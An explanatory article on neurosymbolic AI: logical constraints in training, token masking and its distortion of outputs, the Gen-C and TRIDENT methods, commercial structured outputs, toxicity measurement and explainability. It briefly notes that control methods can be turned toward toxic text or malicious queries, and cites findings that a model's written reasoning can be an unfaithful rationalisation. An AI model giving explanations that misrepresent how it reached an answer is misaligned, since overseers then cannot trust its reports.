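# Neurosymbolic AI and trust: the case for logical constraints on neural networks, and the risk that the same control produces harmful output

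## What neurosymbolic AI and controllable generation are

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbols and rules like those a logician or programmer would write. Its supporters want both the network's ability to handle messy inputs, such as photographs and ordinary language, and readable rules for what the system must or must not do. Interest has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write fluently but still make errors that are hard to foresee.

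In *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, describe a way to train a language model to respect a logical rule. In a paragraph on broader impact, they write that neurosymbolic learning moves the field closer to "models whose behavior is trustworthy, explainable and fair", in areas including driving, medical diagnosis and financial planning. In the same paragraph, they warn that the method used to steer a model away from toxic text can also steer it towards toxic text.

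Their experiments cover only part of this. They measured how often models solved Sudoku puzzles or found valid routes on game maps, and how much toxic text a language model produced. They did not measure explainability or fairness, or use the method to produce harmful output, so both halves of the paragraph are predictions about a class of techniques.

### Networks, language models and rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Given a new input, the network usually returns a probability for each possible answer. For a picture of a pet, the network in a photo app might return 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit, and the app then displays "cat".

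A language model does the same over a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are autoregressive: they produce a sequence one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The word suggestions above a phone keyboard give the idea. Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 0.2 as the first word of a message, and gives "morning" a probability of 0.5 once "good" is there. The message "good morning" then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For a sequence y of n tokens the general rule is

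p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar reads "given".

A logical constraint is a formula that separates permitted outputs from forbidden ones. In Sudoku, for example, each row, column and three-by-three square must contain every digit from 1 to 9. The probability that a network's output satisfies a constraint is the sum of the probabilities the network assigns to all the permitted outputs. A model that puts 0.7 of its probability on valid grids will produce an invalid one three times in ten. Computing that sum can be very hard because there may be exponentially many permitted outputs.

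### Where a rule can enter

Designers can apply a rule at four points. The earliest is the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimize. A designer adds a penalty that grows as the model puts more probability on forbidden outputs. Ahmed and colleagues use a variant of the semantic loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. After training, the model does not check its outputs against the rule, so the rule affects them only through the learned parameters.

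A network can also enforce a rule through one of its own layers, which assigns zero probability to every output the rule forbids. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) calls these shield layers. A photo classifier with a layer for the rule "every cat is an animal" could never attach the label "cat" without the label "animal", whatever its parameters.

Language models offer a third place to apply constraints, because they generate text one token at a time. This process is called decoding, and *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual way to constrain it. At each step, a separate program checks whether adding each token in the vocabulary to the text so far would still satisfy the constraint. The program returns a mask of ones and zeros. The system sets the probability of each token marked zero to zero and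 draws the next token from the rest. The model's parameters don't change. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), existing systems differ mainly in how they write the constraint. Some use regular expressions (a notation for patterns in strings) and others use grammars. The crudest version is word banning, in which the system gives zero probability to every word on a list of slurs and profanities.

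Finally, the rule can stay outside the network. The network generates an output, and a conventional program runs, checks, repairs or rejects it. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, a network generates proof steps and the proof language Lean verifies them.

These arrangements differ in how strongly they constrain a model's output. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Training makes a soft constraint more likely to hold but does not guarantee it for any particular output; penalties in the loss are soft constraints. A hard constraint is one that the method guarantees for every output, and layers, masks and outside checkers can all provide that guarantee. However, a mask that checks only the text so far may approve every token and still leave a sentence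 or a program unfinished when the model reaches its length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* therefore presents ensuring that the finished text satisfies the constraint as an advance.

In the required-keyword tests in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), the methods with a guarantee satisfied the constraint every time, while earlier control methods satisfied it between 47.0% and 98.8% of the time. A single system can also combine hard conditions with soft guidance. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats compiling and passing the required tests as hard conditions, and uses the share of tests passed so far as soft guidance toward meeting them.

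The vocabulary varies between papers. Ahmed and colleagues use "hard symbolic knowledge" to mean a strict yes-or-no rule, but their training only makes the rule more likely to hold and does not guarantee it. A hard constraint also doesn't ensure that an output is good. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes generation under constraints as control over form but not content. For example, a prescription can match the required template in every field and name the wrong drug.

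### What counts as neurosymbolic

Researchers disagree about which methods count as neurosymbolic. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that the field lacks a clear definition and that papers apply the term to methods with no structured symbolic part. They reserve the term for networks combined with solvers, logical rules or explicit schemas of states and actions.

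In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet similarly require a neurosymbolic system to use symbols with well-defined meanings directly in learning or inference. They class a chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds as "adjacent context", because it doesn't meet this requirement. A chatbot that writes a formal database query does meet it, provided a query engine checks and executes the query.

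Chiatti and colleagues define the term much more broadly, in a seventeen-author paper that grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They allow the symbolic part to be any computer program, including one that a language model calls as a tool, and they analyse AlphaGo and tool-using language models as neurosymbolic systems. By this definition, a large share of today's commercial assistants are neurosymbolic. This breadth makes the definition less useful for discussing trust, because a web search or a calculator places no limit on what the model writes afterwards. Chiatti and colleagues note that such systems depend on which tool the model picks and how it uses the result, and that both steps are often brittle. The narrower test fits claims about trustworthiness better because it includes only systems with a rule to obey.

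### Controllable generation and dual use

Controllable generation means making a generative model's output have a chosen property. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, give it two requirements. The text must meet the control condition, such as a topic, a style, a sentiment or the absence of abuse, and it must stay fluent, helpful and varied while doing so. In symbols, the condition C joins the earlier tokens as something on which each new token depends:

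p(y | C) = p(y₁ | C) × p(y₂ | y₁, C) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, C).

Controllable generation overlaps only partly with neurosymbolic AI. A network that solves Sudoku under a logical rule is neurosymbolic but does not involve controlling text. Many methods of controlling text use no written rule. For example, a developer can train the model further on cheerful text or ask for cheerfulness in the prompt. Detoxification, which means reducing toxic text in a model's output, belongs to both fields when the developer states the aim as a formula, as Ahmed and colleagues did with a constraint that forbids a list of words.

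The equation places no restriction on C, so the technique is dual-use, meaning it can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Liang and colleagues remark that no absolute standard makes positive sentiment better than neutral sentiment, and that the right condition depends on the application. The concern extends beyond toxic language. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a method that guarantees the output satisfies its constraints, recommends it for software that must call other software reliably, and warns that a misuser could generate database queries that are valid in form but malicious in effect. How much a misuser gains over existing means, known as the marginal risk, is a separate question.

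### How researchers measure toxicity

Much of the research on detoxification has relied on one automatic toxicity scorer and one set of prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The prompts come from English sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, so that the rarer toxic sentences would be well represented. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not.

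The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, an online classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues let a model write 25 continuations of each prompt and counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's continuations. For two prompts with highest scores of 0.9 and 0.3, toxicity probability would be 0.5 and expected maximum toxicity 0.6.

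Both figures describe the worst of many tries, so they are well above the toxicity of typical output. If a model produces a toxic continuation 3% of the time, independently on each try, its toxicity probability is 53% with 25 tries and 26% with 10. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a similar multilingual benchmark, uses 10, so its figures are not directly comparable with the older ones.

Results differ between papers even when the number of tries is fixed at 25. On non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 48% for the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Three years later, Ahmed and colleagues reported 25% for the same model. Changes to the classifier in the meantime may account for some of the difference. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one paper than across papers.

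The classifier also has known faults. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for text from the web. They also cite findings that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", partly because the detectors rely on swearwords and other single words. Perspective's scores may therefore overstate how much a method that bans swearwords reduces toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

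A model can easily get a low toxicity score by writing nonsense or nothing. When Ahmed and colleagues tried a rival method on a sample of the prompts, it returned empty text for at least 30% of them. Researchers therefore also report perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 26, close to GPT-2's score on ordinary web text in the same paper, means that the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. A model that bans words by giving them zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one of them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore scored the word-banning models on the less toxic half of the text, so those scores are not comparable with the rest.

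### Four properties behind the word "trustworthy"

People often conflate four properties under the word "trustworthy", though each requires different evidence. A system is predictable to the extent that people can say in advance what its outputs will or will not be like. It is explainable if a person can find out why it gave a particular output. It is auditable if an outsider can check from records whether it followed its rules. It is fair if it does not unjustifiably treat people worse because of the group they belong to.

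The research literature distinguishes between some of these. Chiatti and colleagues rate a system's assurances and its ability to explain itself on separate scales. AlphaProof illustrates the difference, since Lean verifies its proof but the system cannot explain why it proposed a given intermediate result. Marra and colleagues point out that a trace of the symbolic reasoning is faithful to that reasoning but does not explain how the network arrived at the symbols. For accountability, Mättas and colleagues want an explicit record, such as an audit log, and a working procedure in which somebody uses it, in addition to a readable rule.

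Fairness is the least related to the other three. A lender could program its system to refuse every applicant from one district, publish the rule and log each decision. Applicants would know the outcome beforehand and the reason for it, and an inspector could confirm that the lender had applied the rule without exception. The system could still be grossly unfair if most people in the district belonged to one ethnic minority.

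## The case that logical rules make a model predictable

A hard constraint guarantees that every output of a system satisfies a logical formula, so anyone who can read the formula knows something about the output in advance, whatever the input. Developers usually find out what a neural network will do by testing it, which supports weaker predictions. If a network breaks a rule in 3 of 1,000 test cases, they can expect a similar rate on similar inputs, but they can't say which input will cause the next failure, and the rate may rise when the inputs change. Because a hard constraint holds for every input, other programs can rely on it. For example, a payment program that takes its instructions from a language model needs no code for a missing amount if the constraint guarantees that every instruction includes one.

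The argument also has a weaker version, which starts from the same sum. When nobody can guarantee that the network will obey the rule, a developer may still be able to calculate how likely it is to obey, and train it until that probability is high.

### The probability of a rule

Write α for a constraint and y ⊨ α for "the output y satisfies α". The probability that the rule holds, which is the total for all the permitted outputs, is then

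p(α) = Σ p(y), over every y such that y ⊨ α.

Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced the semantic loss in 2018. It is −ln p(α), where p(α) is the total probability the network puts on permitted outputs. The loss is zero when p(α) is 1 and grows without limit as p(α) approaches zero.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule "cat implies animal, and dog implies animal". Suppose that a network labelling a picture gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.2 and "animal" 0.7, and that the three labels are independent of each other. There are eight possible outputs:

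| Cat | Dog | Animal | Probability | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.07 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.28 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 0.07 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 0.28 | yes |
| no | no | no | 0.12 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.03 | no |
| yes | no | no | 0.12 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.03 | no |

The probabilities of the permitted rows add up to 0.82. A shorter calculation gives the same answer. If the "animal" label is present, which has probability 0.7, the rule holds whatever the other labels are. If it is absent, the rule holds only when "cat" and "dog" are absent too. All three are absent with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, and 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82. The semantic loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20.

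Training can reduce the loss by changing any of the three probabilities. Raising the probability of "animal" from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the probability that the rule holds to 0.94, while lowering "cat" from 0.5 to 0.3 would increase it only to about 0.87. Because the loss varies smoothly with each probability, standard training software can calculate which changes reduce it and by how much.

Many earlier methods used a cruder calculation that replaces the logical operators with arithmetic on degrees of truth. One version scores "cat implies animal" as 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 and "dog implies animal" as 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, then multiplies them to get 0.80. The result is too low because the two halves of the rule are not independent, since both involve the label "animal". With twenty species at 0.5 each, the same method would score the rule at about 0.04, although the rule would hold at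 least 70% of the time. The semantic loss avoids this error because it depends only on which outputs satisfy the rule.

### Computing the sum on a circuit

Listing every output soon becomes impossible. With 100 species in place of cat and dog, the table would have 2¹⁰¹ rows, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Compiling the rule into a circuit, a graph of AND and OR nodes, often avoids the list. For cat and dog the circuit is

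[animal AND (cat OR not cat) AND (dog OR not dog)] OR [not animal AND not cat AND not dog].

To evaluate the circuit, a program puts each label's probability at the matching leaf, multiplies at every AND node and adds at every OR node. The left branch gives 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.7, the right branch gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the top node adds them to get 0.82. Each further species adds only a few nodes, so the circuit for 100 species remains small, and the time for one pass is proportional to the number of connections.

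The arithmetic is correct only if the circuit has the right shape. The inputs to an AND node must involve different labels, because multiplying their probabilities assumes the inputs are independent. The inputs to an OR node must never be true at the same time, because adding their probabilities would otherwise count some outputs twice. Ahmed and colleagues also require the inputs to each OR node to mention the same labels, which is why the left branch contains the seemingly useless "cat or not cat".

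Any logical formula has a circuit of this shape, but the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. Its size also depends on the order in which the compiler processes the variables, and finding the best order is very hard. Computing p(α) exactly is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The method works in practice because many useful rules have compact circuits.

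### Why language models are harder

The circuit for cat and dog required a single probability at each leaf, and independence made this possible. An autoregressive model has no single probability for "dog" as the tenth word of a sentence, because that probability depends on the nine words before it.

Even a simple rule's exact probability then becomes intractable to compute. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) gives the example of requiring a sentence to end with "dog". For a ten-token sentence, a program would have to add up the probabilities of every sentence that ends that way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² of them. A developer can estimate the total by generating 1,000 sentences and counting how many end with "dog", but the count alone doesn't show how to adjust the model's parameters to raise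 that probability.

### Pseudo-semantic loss, step by step

The pseudo-semantic loss replaces the impossible sum with one over the neighbourhood of a single output. Suppose a model assigns the labels cat, dog and animal in order, each depending on those before it.

The program first draws a sample from the model, say "cat, not dog, animal". It then changes each position in turn, leaving the others unchanged, which gives three neighbours: one without the cat, one with a dog added and one without the animal. Next it runs the sample and its neighbours through the model to get their probabilities. Suppose these are 0.30 for the sample, 0.20 without the cat, 0.10 with the dog and 0.10 without the animal.

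The program then normalises at each position by dividing by the total for the alternatives there. With the other two labels held fixed, "cat" has probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 for "dog" and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for "animal". The program feeds these three numbers to the leaves of the circuit as if the labels were independent. The circuit returns 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.825, and the loss is −log 0.825, or about 0.19. Training repeats the procedure with fresh samples.

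In symbols, the program replaces the model's distribution near a sample y with

p̃(z) = p(z₁ | y₋₁) × p(z₂ | y₋₂) × … × p(zₙ | y₋ₙ),

where y₋ᵢ stands for the sample with its i-th token left out. Every factor depends on the sample but not on the rest of z, and this is what allows the circuit to work.

However, the result is an approximation, reliable only near the sample. Ahmed and colleagues checked it on GPT-2. The model's own distribution had an entropy, a measure of spread, of about 81 bits, and the local one had about 35, so the approximation covers a much smaller range of sentences. Within that range it stayed fairly close to the original, with an average divergence of 4.8 bits. The researchers say it isn't clear what guarantees the method can offer in general. It also takes a lot of computation. Changing the tokens of a 20-token sentence one at a time to every alternative in a vocabulary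 of 50,000 produces about a million sentences. Because their computing power was limited, they considered only 480 tokens at each position when they applied the method to GPT-2.

### What training with a rule achieved

Ahmed and colleagues tested the pseudo-semantic loss on two kinds of puzzle. The Sudoku set has 9,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing, each with ten empty cells. A recurrent network, which fills in one cell at a time, solved 22.4% of the test puzzles after ordinary training and 28.2% after training with the loss.

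The other task uses maps from the computer game Warcraft II, divided into a grid of 12 by 12 tiles. The network is given a picture of the map and must produce the easiest route from the top left corner to the bottom right, without data on how hard each kind of terrain is to cross. The rule requires only that the steps form a connected route between the two corners. Training with the rule raised the share of valid routes from 76.6% to 79%, and the share of easiest routes from 62% to 66%.

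Training with the rules made valid outputs modestly more likely but did not guarantee them. About one route in five was still invalid, and the network still failed on more than seven Sudokus in ten. Most of the improvement on the maps came from generating routes step by step. A network that predicted all the steps at once produced valid routes 56.9% of the time. Step-by-step generation added about 20 percentage points, and the rule added a little over two. Marra and colleagues note that this kind of penalty lets the training process trade the rule off against other goals. A user can predict roughly how often the finished network will break the rule on similar maps, but ordinary testing also provides that kind of knowledge.

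### Token masking and how it distorts the output

Masking the next token provides a guarantee that a training penalty does not. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if generation finishes, the output satisfies the grammar, because after every step the text can still be completed validly.

However, masking doesn't always select the valid output that the model was most likely to produce. Suppose a company restricts its support assistant to two replies, "I can help with that" and "Please call us", and a customer asks for something the assistant can't do. The model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first word because it is very likely to write "I can't help with that". After "I", the permitted ending "can help with that" has a probability of only 0.01. The model gives "Please" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, and "call us" then has a probability of 0.9.

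Both first words can begin a permitted reply, so the mask allows both. The assistant picks "I" 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to finish with "can help with that". Without the mask, the model would have written that sentence 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of the time and "Please call us" 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. "I can help with that" should therefore make up about 9% of permitted replies (0.009 / 0.099), but masking raises its share to 90%. The reply always satisfies the rule, but it usually means the opposite of what the model would have written.

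The formulas show where the error comes from. Exact conditioning on a rule divides the probability of every permitted output by the same number:

p(y | α) = p(y) / p(α).

After each mask, the system rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. This amounts to dividing by a product that differs from one output to another:

p_mask(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where Zᵢ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step i. In the example, masking multiplies the probability of "I can help with that" by 100 and that of "Please call us" by only 1.1. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as a ratio: if the model finds one valid output twice as probable as another, a constrained system should still produce it twice as often. Masking breaks this whenever the products differ.

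*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same fault with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, so 17 strings are valid. If the model treats all strings as equally likely, each valid one should appear with probability 1/17. Under masking, 00000 appears half the time, because half of all strings start with 0 and the mask then allows only more 0s.

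To remove the distortion, a system would have to multiply the probability of each candidate token by the probability that the model will then complete a valid output. In the support example, that means comparing 0.9 × 0.01 with 0.1 × 0.9, which gives the right proportions. But for a language model, the probability of a valid completion is another sum over an astronomical number of endings, so every practical correction estimates it.

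### Gen-C: sample, reweight and resample

Gen-C, the method in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, combines a guarantee with a correction of this kind. It needs no further training. It uses the same neighbourhood as the pseudo-semantic loss, but during generation.

Gen-C first has the model write a text without applying the rule. It builds the local distribution around that text and passes it up through the circuit, as before. It then works back down from the top, picking one branch at every OR node in proportion to the branch's share of the probability. In the circuit for cat and dog, it takes the "animal" branch with probability 0.70 / 0.82, or 85%, and the other with probability 15%. Whatever it picks, the result satisfies the rule. In the paper's example, a sentence that starts "He's full of" and ends in a swearword becomes "He's full time employed".

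A text that Gen-C produces this way stays close to the original draft, but it may be one that the model would rarely write. Gen-C therefore makes several candidates and gives each a weight. For a draft d and a repaired text y, the weight is

w = p(y) × p̃_y(d) / (p(d) × p̃_d(y | α)).

The denominator is the probability that the procedure produces this pair of draft and repaired text. The numerator is the model's own probability for the repaired text, times the probability of getting from the repaired text back to the draft. A text gets a large weight if the model would write it often but the procedure rarely produces it. Gen-C then draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

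The support example shows the effect of reweighting when masking supplies the candidates. Out of ten candidates, about nine will be "I can help with that" and one will be "Please call us". Correct weighting gives each of the nine 0.01 for every 0.9 it gives the other. The nine together weigh 0.09, so the final draw yields "I can help with that" about 9% of the time, which is the correct rate. With only five candidates, there is a 59% chance that all five are the same wrong sentence, which reweighting cannot fix.

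For this reason, the paper's theorem guarantees that the returned text always satisfies the constraint, but the text follows the model's own distribution among the permitted texts only as the number of candidates grows without limit. In their language experiments, Ahmed and colleagues drew five candidates per sentence.

The proof of the theorem also has to account for the different ways a language model can build the same word from tokens. A rule that forbids one token sequence might miss the same word in another. Gen-C converts each candidate to its standard tokens, checks it again and gives zero weight to any that fails.

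On the Warcraft maps, Gen-C used the same kind of network as in the earlier experiment. "Oversampling" in the table means drawing many routes from the network without a rule and then resampling among them.

| Method | Cheapest route | Valid route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Training with pseudo-semantic loss | 66.0% | 79.0% |
| Oversampling | 69.1% | 84.5% |
| Gen-C | 78.1% | 100% |

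The hard constraint in the last row makes it predictable that every route will connect the two corners. More than a fifth of the routes are still not the lowest-cost ones, because the rule doesn't restrict cost.

Gen-C with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, solved 100% of Sudokus with ten empty cells. In the paper's table, GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 26.2%. The abstract lists "GPT4-o", a larger model, instead of GPT-4o mini.

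The comparison is weak evidence about the language models. A proper Sudoku has exactly one grid that satisfies the rule and keeps the given digits, so any method that guarantees both must return the right answer, however bad the model is at Sudoku. The circuit solved the puzzles, and the two commercial models had no such help. Both models also date from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have replaced them several times since. Nobody appears to have published scores for current models on the same puzzles. An assistant that can run code doesn't need to solve a Sudoku token by token, because it can pass the grid to a conventional solver.

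Newer evidence from other tasks points to smaller gains. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested open models released between 2024 and 2026 on a word puzzle that requires joining the last letters of several names. For Qwen3.5-9B, a mask on the final answer raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. A rule helps most when it nearly determines the answer, as in Sudoku, and much less when many wrong answers also satisfy it.

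### Guaranteeing a finished text, and correcting the mask cheaply

*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens to make sure that a masked text is complete before it reaches the length limit. In the paper's example, a text must contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. TRIDENT compiles this rule into an automaton, a diagram whose states record which of the words have appeared, and computes the fewest tokens needed to get from each state to a valid ending. "Politician" takes three tokens, "cat" one and the end marker one, so the total at the start is five. The decoder rejects any token after which the shortest valid ending would no longer fit.

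Collura and colleagues prove that the resulting text satisfies the rule if any text within the length limit can. The method searches for a probable text but may not find the most probable one. Like the circuit, the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

Correcting the distortion also slows generation. Özgü and colleagues report that a method based on repeated resampling ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking. Their alternative is a small model that estimates the probability of a valid ending from information the masking software already keeps, such as its current position in the grammar. They fit the model to 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, then use its estimates to adjust the probabilities of the tokens that the mask allows. Forbidden tokens stay blocked, so the guarantee still holds. In tests on logical formulas and database queries, the distance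 from the correct distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of that under masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

### Structured outputs in commercial use

Hard constraints are now used in commercial products as well as research, most commonly for structured output, where a language model must return data in a format the developer has specified. The format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. A schema lists the fields and the type of each. For example, a refund schema might require a customer number, an amount in figures and a reason from a list of five.

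OpenAI launched structured outputs in August 2024. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* promised outputs that match the developer's schema exactly, which the company's earlier JSON mode did not guarantee. Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a public beta for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. The feature is now generally available, and the example code in Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, calls Claude Opus 5.5. Google's *Structured output* describes the same feature for Gemini models and recommends it for extracting data, classifying text and preparing inputs for other programs. People who run open models can use it too. According to Özgü and colleagues, the masking engine XGrammar is built into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models.

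The gain in predictability can be large for developers whose software uses a model's output. The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, used Gemini to divide broadcasts into stories. Its report, *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output*, says that with some prompts as many as half of the JSON objects were invalid, even though the team kept adding routines to repair them. It describes the results after the switch to structured output as "nearly flawless". This is one user's account without a controlled test, but it describes the problem that structured output addresses.

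Providers and researchers acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. Vercel's *Anthropic Messages Structured Outputs with AI Gateway* says that the schema constrains completed responses, and tells developers to check for refusals, errors and token limits before using the result. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) similarly says that the guarantee from masking in general covers the decoding procedure, but not whether the program ends or whether its content is correct.

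The difference between correct form and correct content matters more when a model uses tools. Anthropic and Google Cloud both offer a strict mode for a model's calls to other software, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes it as a guarantee that the arguments match the tool's schema. An agent in strict mode will never send a malformed request to a booking system, but it may still book the wrong flight.

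### The cost in speed and quality

The provider has to turn each new schema into a grammar before the model can use it. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, gave this as a reason for leaving the strict setting off by default. The first request with a new schema is slow, and OpenAI supports only part of the schema language to keep the rest fast. In *Documentation issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained of waiting ten seconds for a "hello" from a small, fast model with six functions attached. Later requests with the same schema are much quicker because providers store the compiled grammar. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps it for 24 hours, according to HKU SPACE's *Structured outputs on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), which appears to reprint a text by Amazon.

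Sanders also wrote that failures with structured outputs are "rarer but more catastrophic". A model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop and keep producing technically valid text. Without the constraints, it might have written an apology or broken the format, either of which would have been easy to detect.

Researchers disagree about whether masking makes answers worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a "projection tax", a distortion that accumulates at every step where the model assigns little probability to the valid tokens. Several earlier studies found that models reason less accurately when they have to follow a strict format. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most of these studies did not isolate the effect of masking, because the constrained models also received different prompts and answer formats. When they held the prompt and format constant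 across eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or beat free generation. Rules that also excluded impossible answers gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%.

They support this with a proof. If the right answer satisfies the rule and the model's preceding reasoning stays the same, masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer, because it divides that probability by numbers no larger than one. The proof depends on counting an answer in the wrong format as wrong, which is reasonable when software has to read the answer but less so when a person does.

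The proof is consistent with the evidence of distortion. In the support example, suppose the right reply is "Please call us". The unconstrained model writes it 9% of the time and the masked model 10%, while exact conditioning would produce it 91% of the time. By this standard, masking does no harm compared with having no rule, but it can miss nearly all of the improvement that exact conditioning on the same rule would bring.

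The choice of format can still lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% on the last-letter puzzle when it had to write its reasoning inside the JSON, and its accuracy varied widely between prompts. Accuracy was 89.9% when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer under a mask. Nguyen and colleagues found no general guarantee for rules that govern the reasoning itself, since such a rule may exclude good lines of thought along with bad ones.

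This is a reason for developers to apply the rule late, and only to the part of the output that another program has to read. They can then make firm predictions about that part, but not about the rest of the output. Marra and colleagues consider it an open research problem to determine when a guarantee on one component extends to the behaviour of the whole system.

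## The case that written rules make a model explainable and open to audit

The argument begins with the fact that people can inspect and challenge a written rule. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income. A customer can read that rule, a tester can run it on invented applicants, and a lawyer can argue that 40% is too strict. If the bank raises the limit to 45%, it can record the date and who approved the change. A neural network might refuse the same people, but its policy is spread over millions of parameters, none of which represents debt or income by itself.

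*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) argues that outsiders can audit a high-stakes system properly only if its designers built it for inspection. Standards such as the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, cover a company's procedures for managing risk but not whether a particular decision was correct. The survey warns of "audit washing", in which an organisation reviews its paperwork instead of its model.

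A written rule also gives people something definite to dispute. Guo and colleagues cite Schmude and others, who interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and distinguish explaining how a system works from explaining why its decision is appropriate by legal and ethical standards. The bank's rule fully provides the first kind of explanation. The bank still has to justify the 40% figure, but the customer knows which figure to challenge.

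### What an explanation can show

Papers in this field use the word "explanation" for the rule itself, for the derivation of a particular output, and for a logical summary of a trained network.

A written rule shows which outputs a system permits. If a refund program can choose only from five listed reasons, the list explains why the output was one of the five, but not why the model chose "damaged goods". A rule that engineers applied only as a training penalty explains even less, because the model might have given the same output without it. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, notes that such penalties can certify compliance without revealing the causes inside the network.

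A derivation shows the steps from premises to an output. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, a network first scores named features of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a simple classifier then names the species from those scores alone. If the answer is wrong, an inspector can check whether the network scored the wing colour wrongly or the classifier gave it too much weight. The inspector can also test whether the answer depended on wing colour by changing "red wing" to "brown wing" and seeing whether the answer changes.

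The derivation doesn't explain why the network detected a red wing. The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a fault known as concept leakage. For example, a network might give slightly higher "red wing" scores to birds photographed over water. The classifier could then use the background, but the record would list only the wing.

Usually no program derives a chatbot's answer from its written reasoning, even though that reasoning looks like a derivation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and Guo and colleagues cite Turpin and others (2023), who showed that written reasoning can be an unfaithful rationalisation. A model's explanation, even a sensible one, therefore lacks the assurance of a derivation that a solver has executed.

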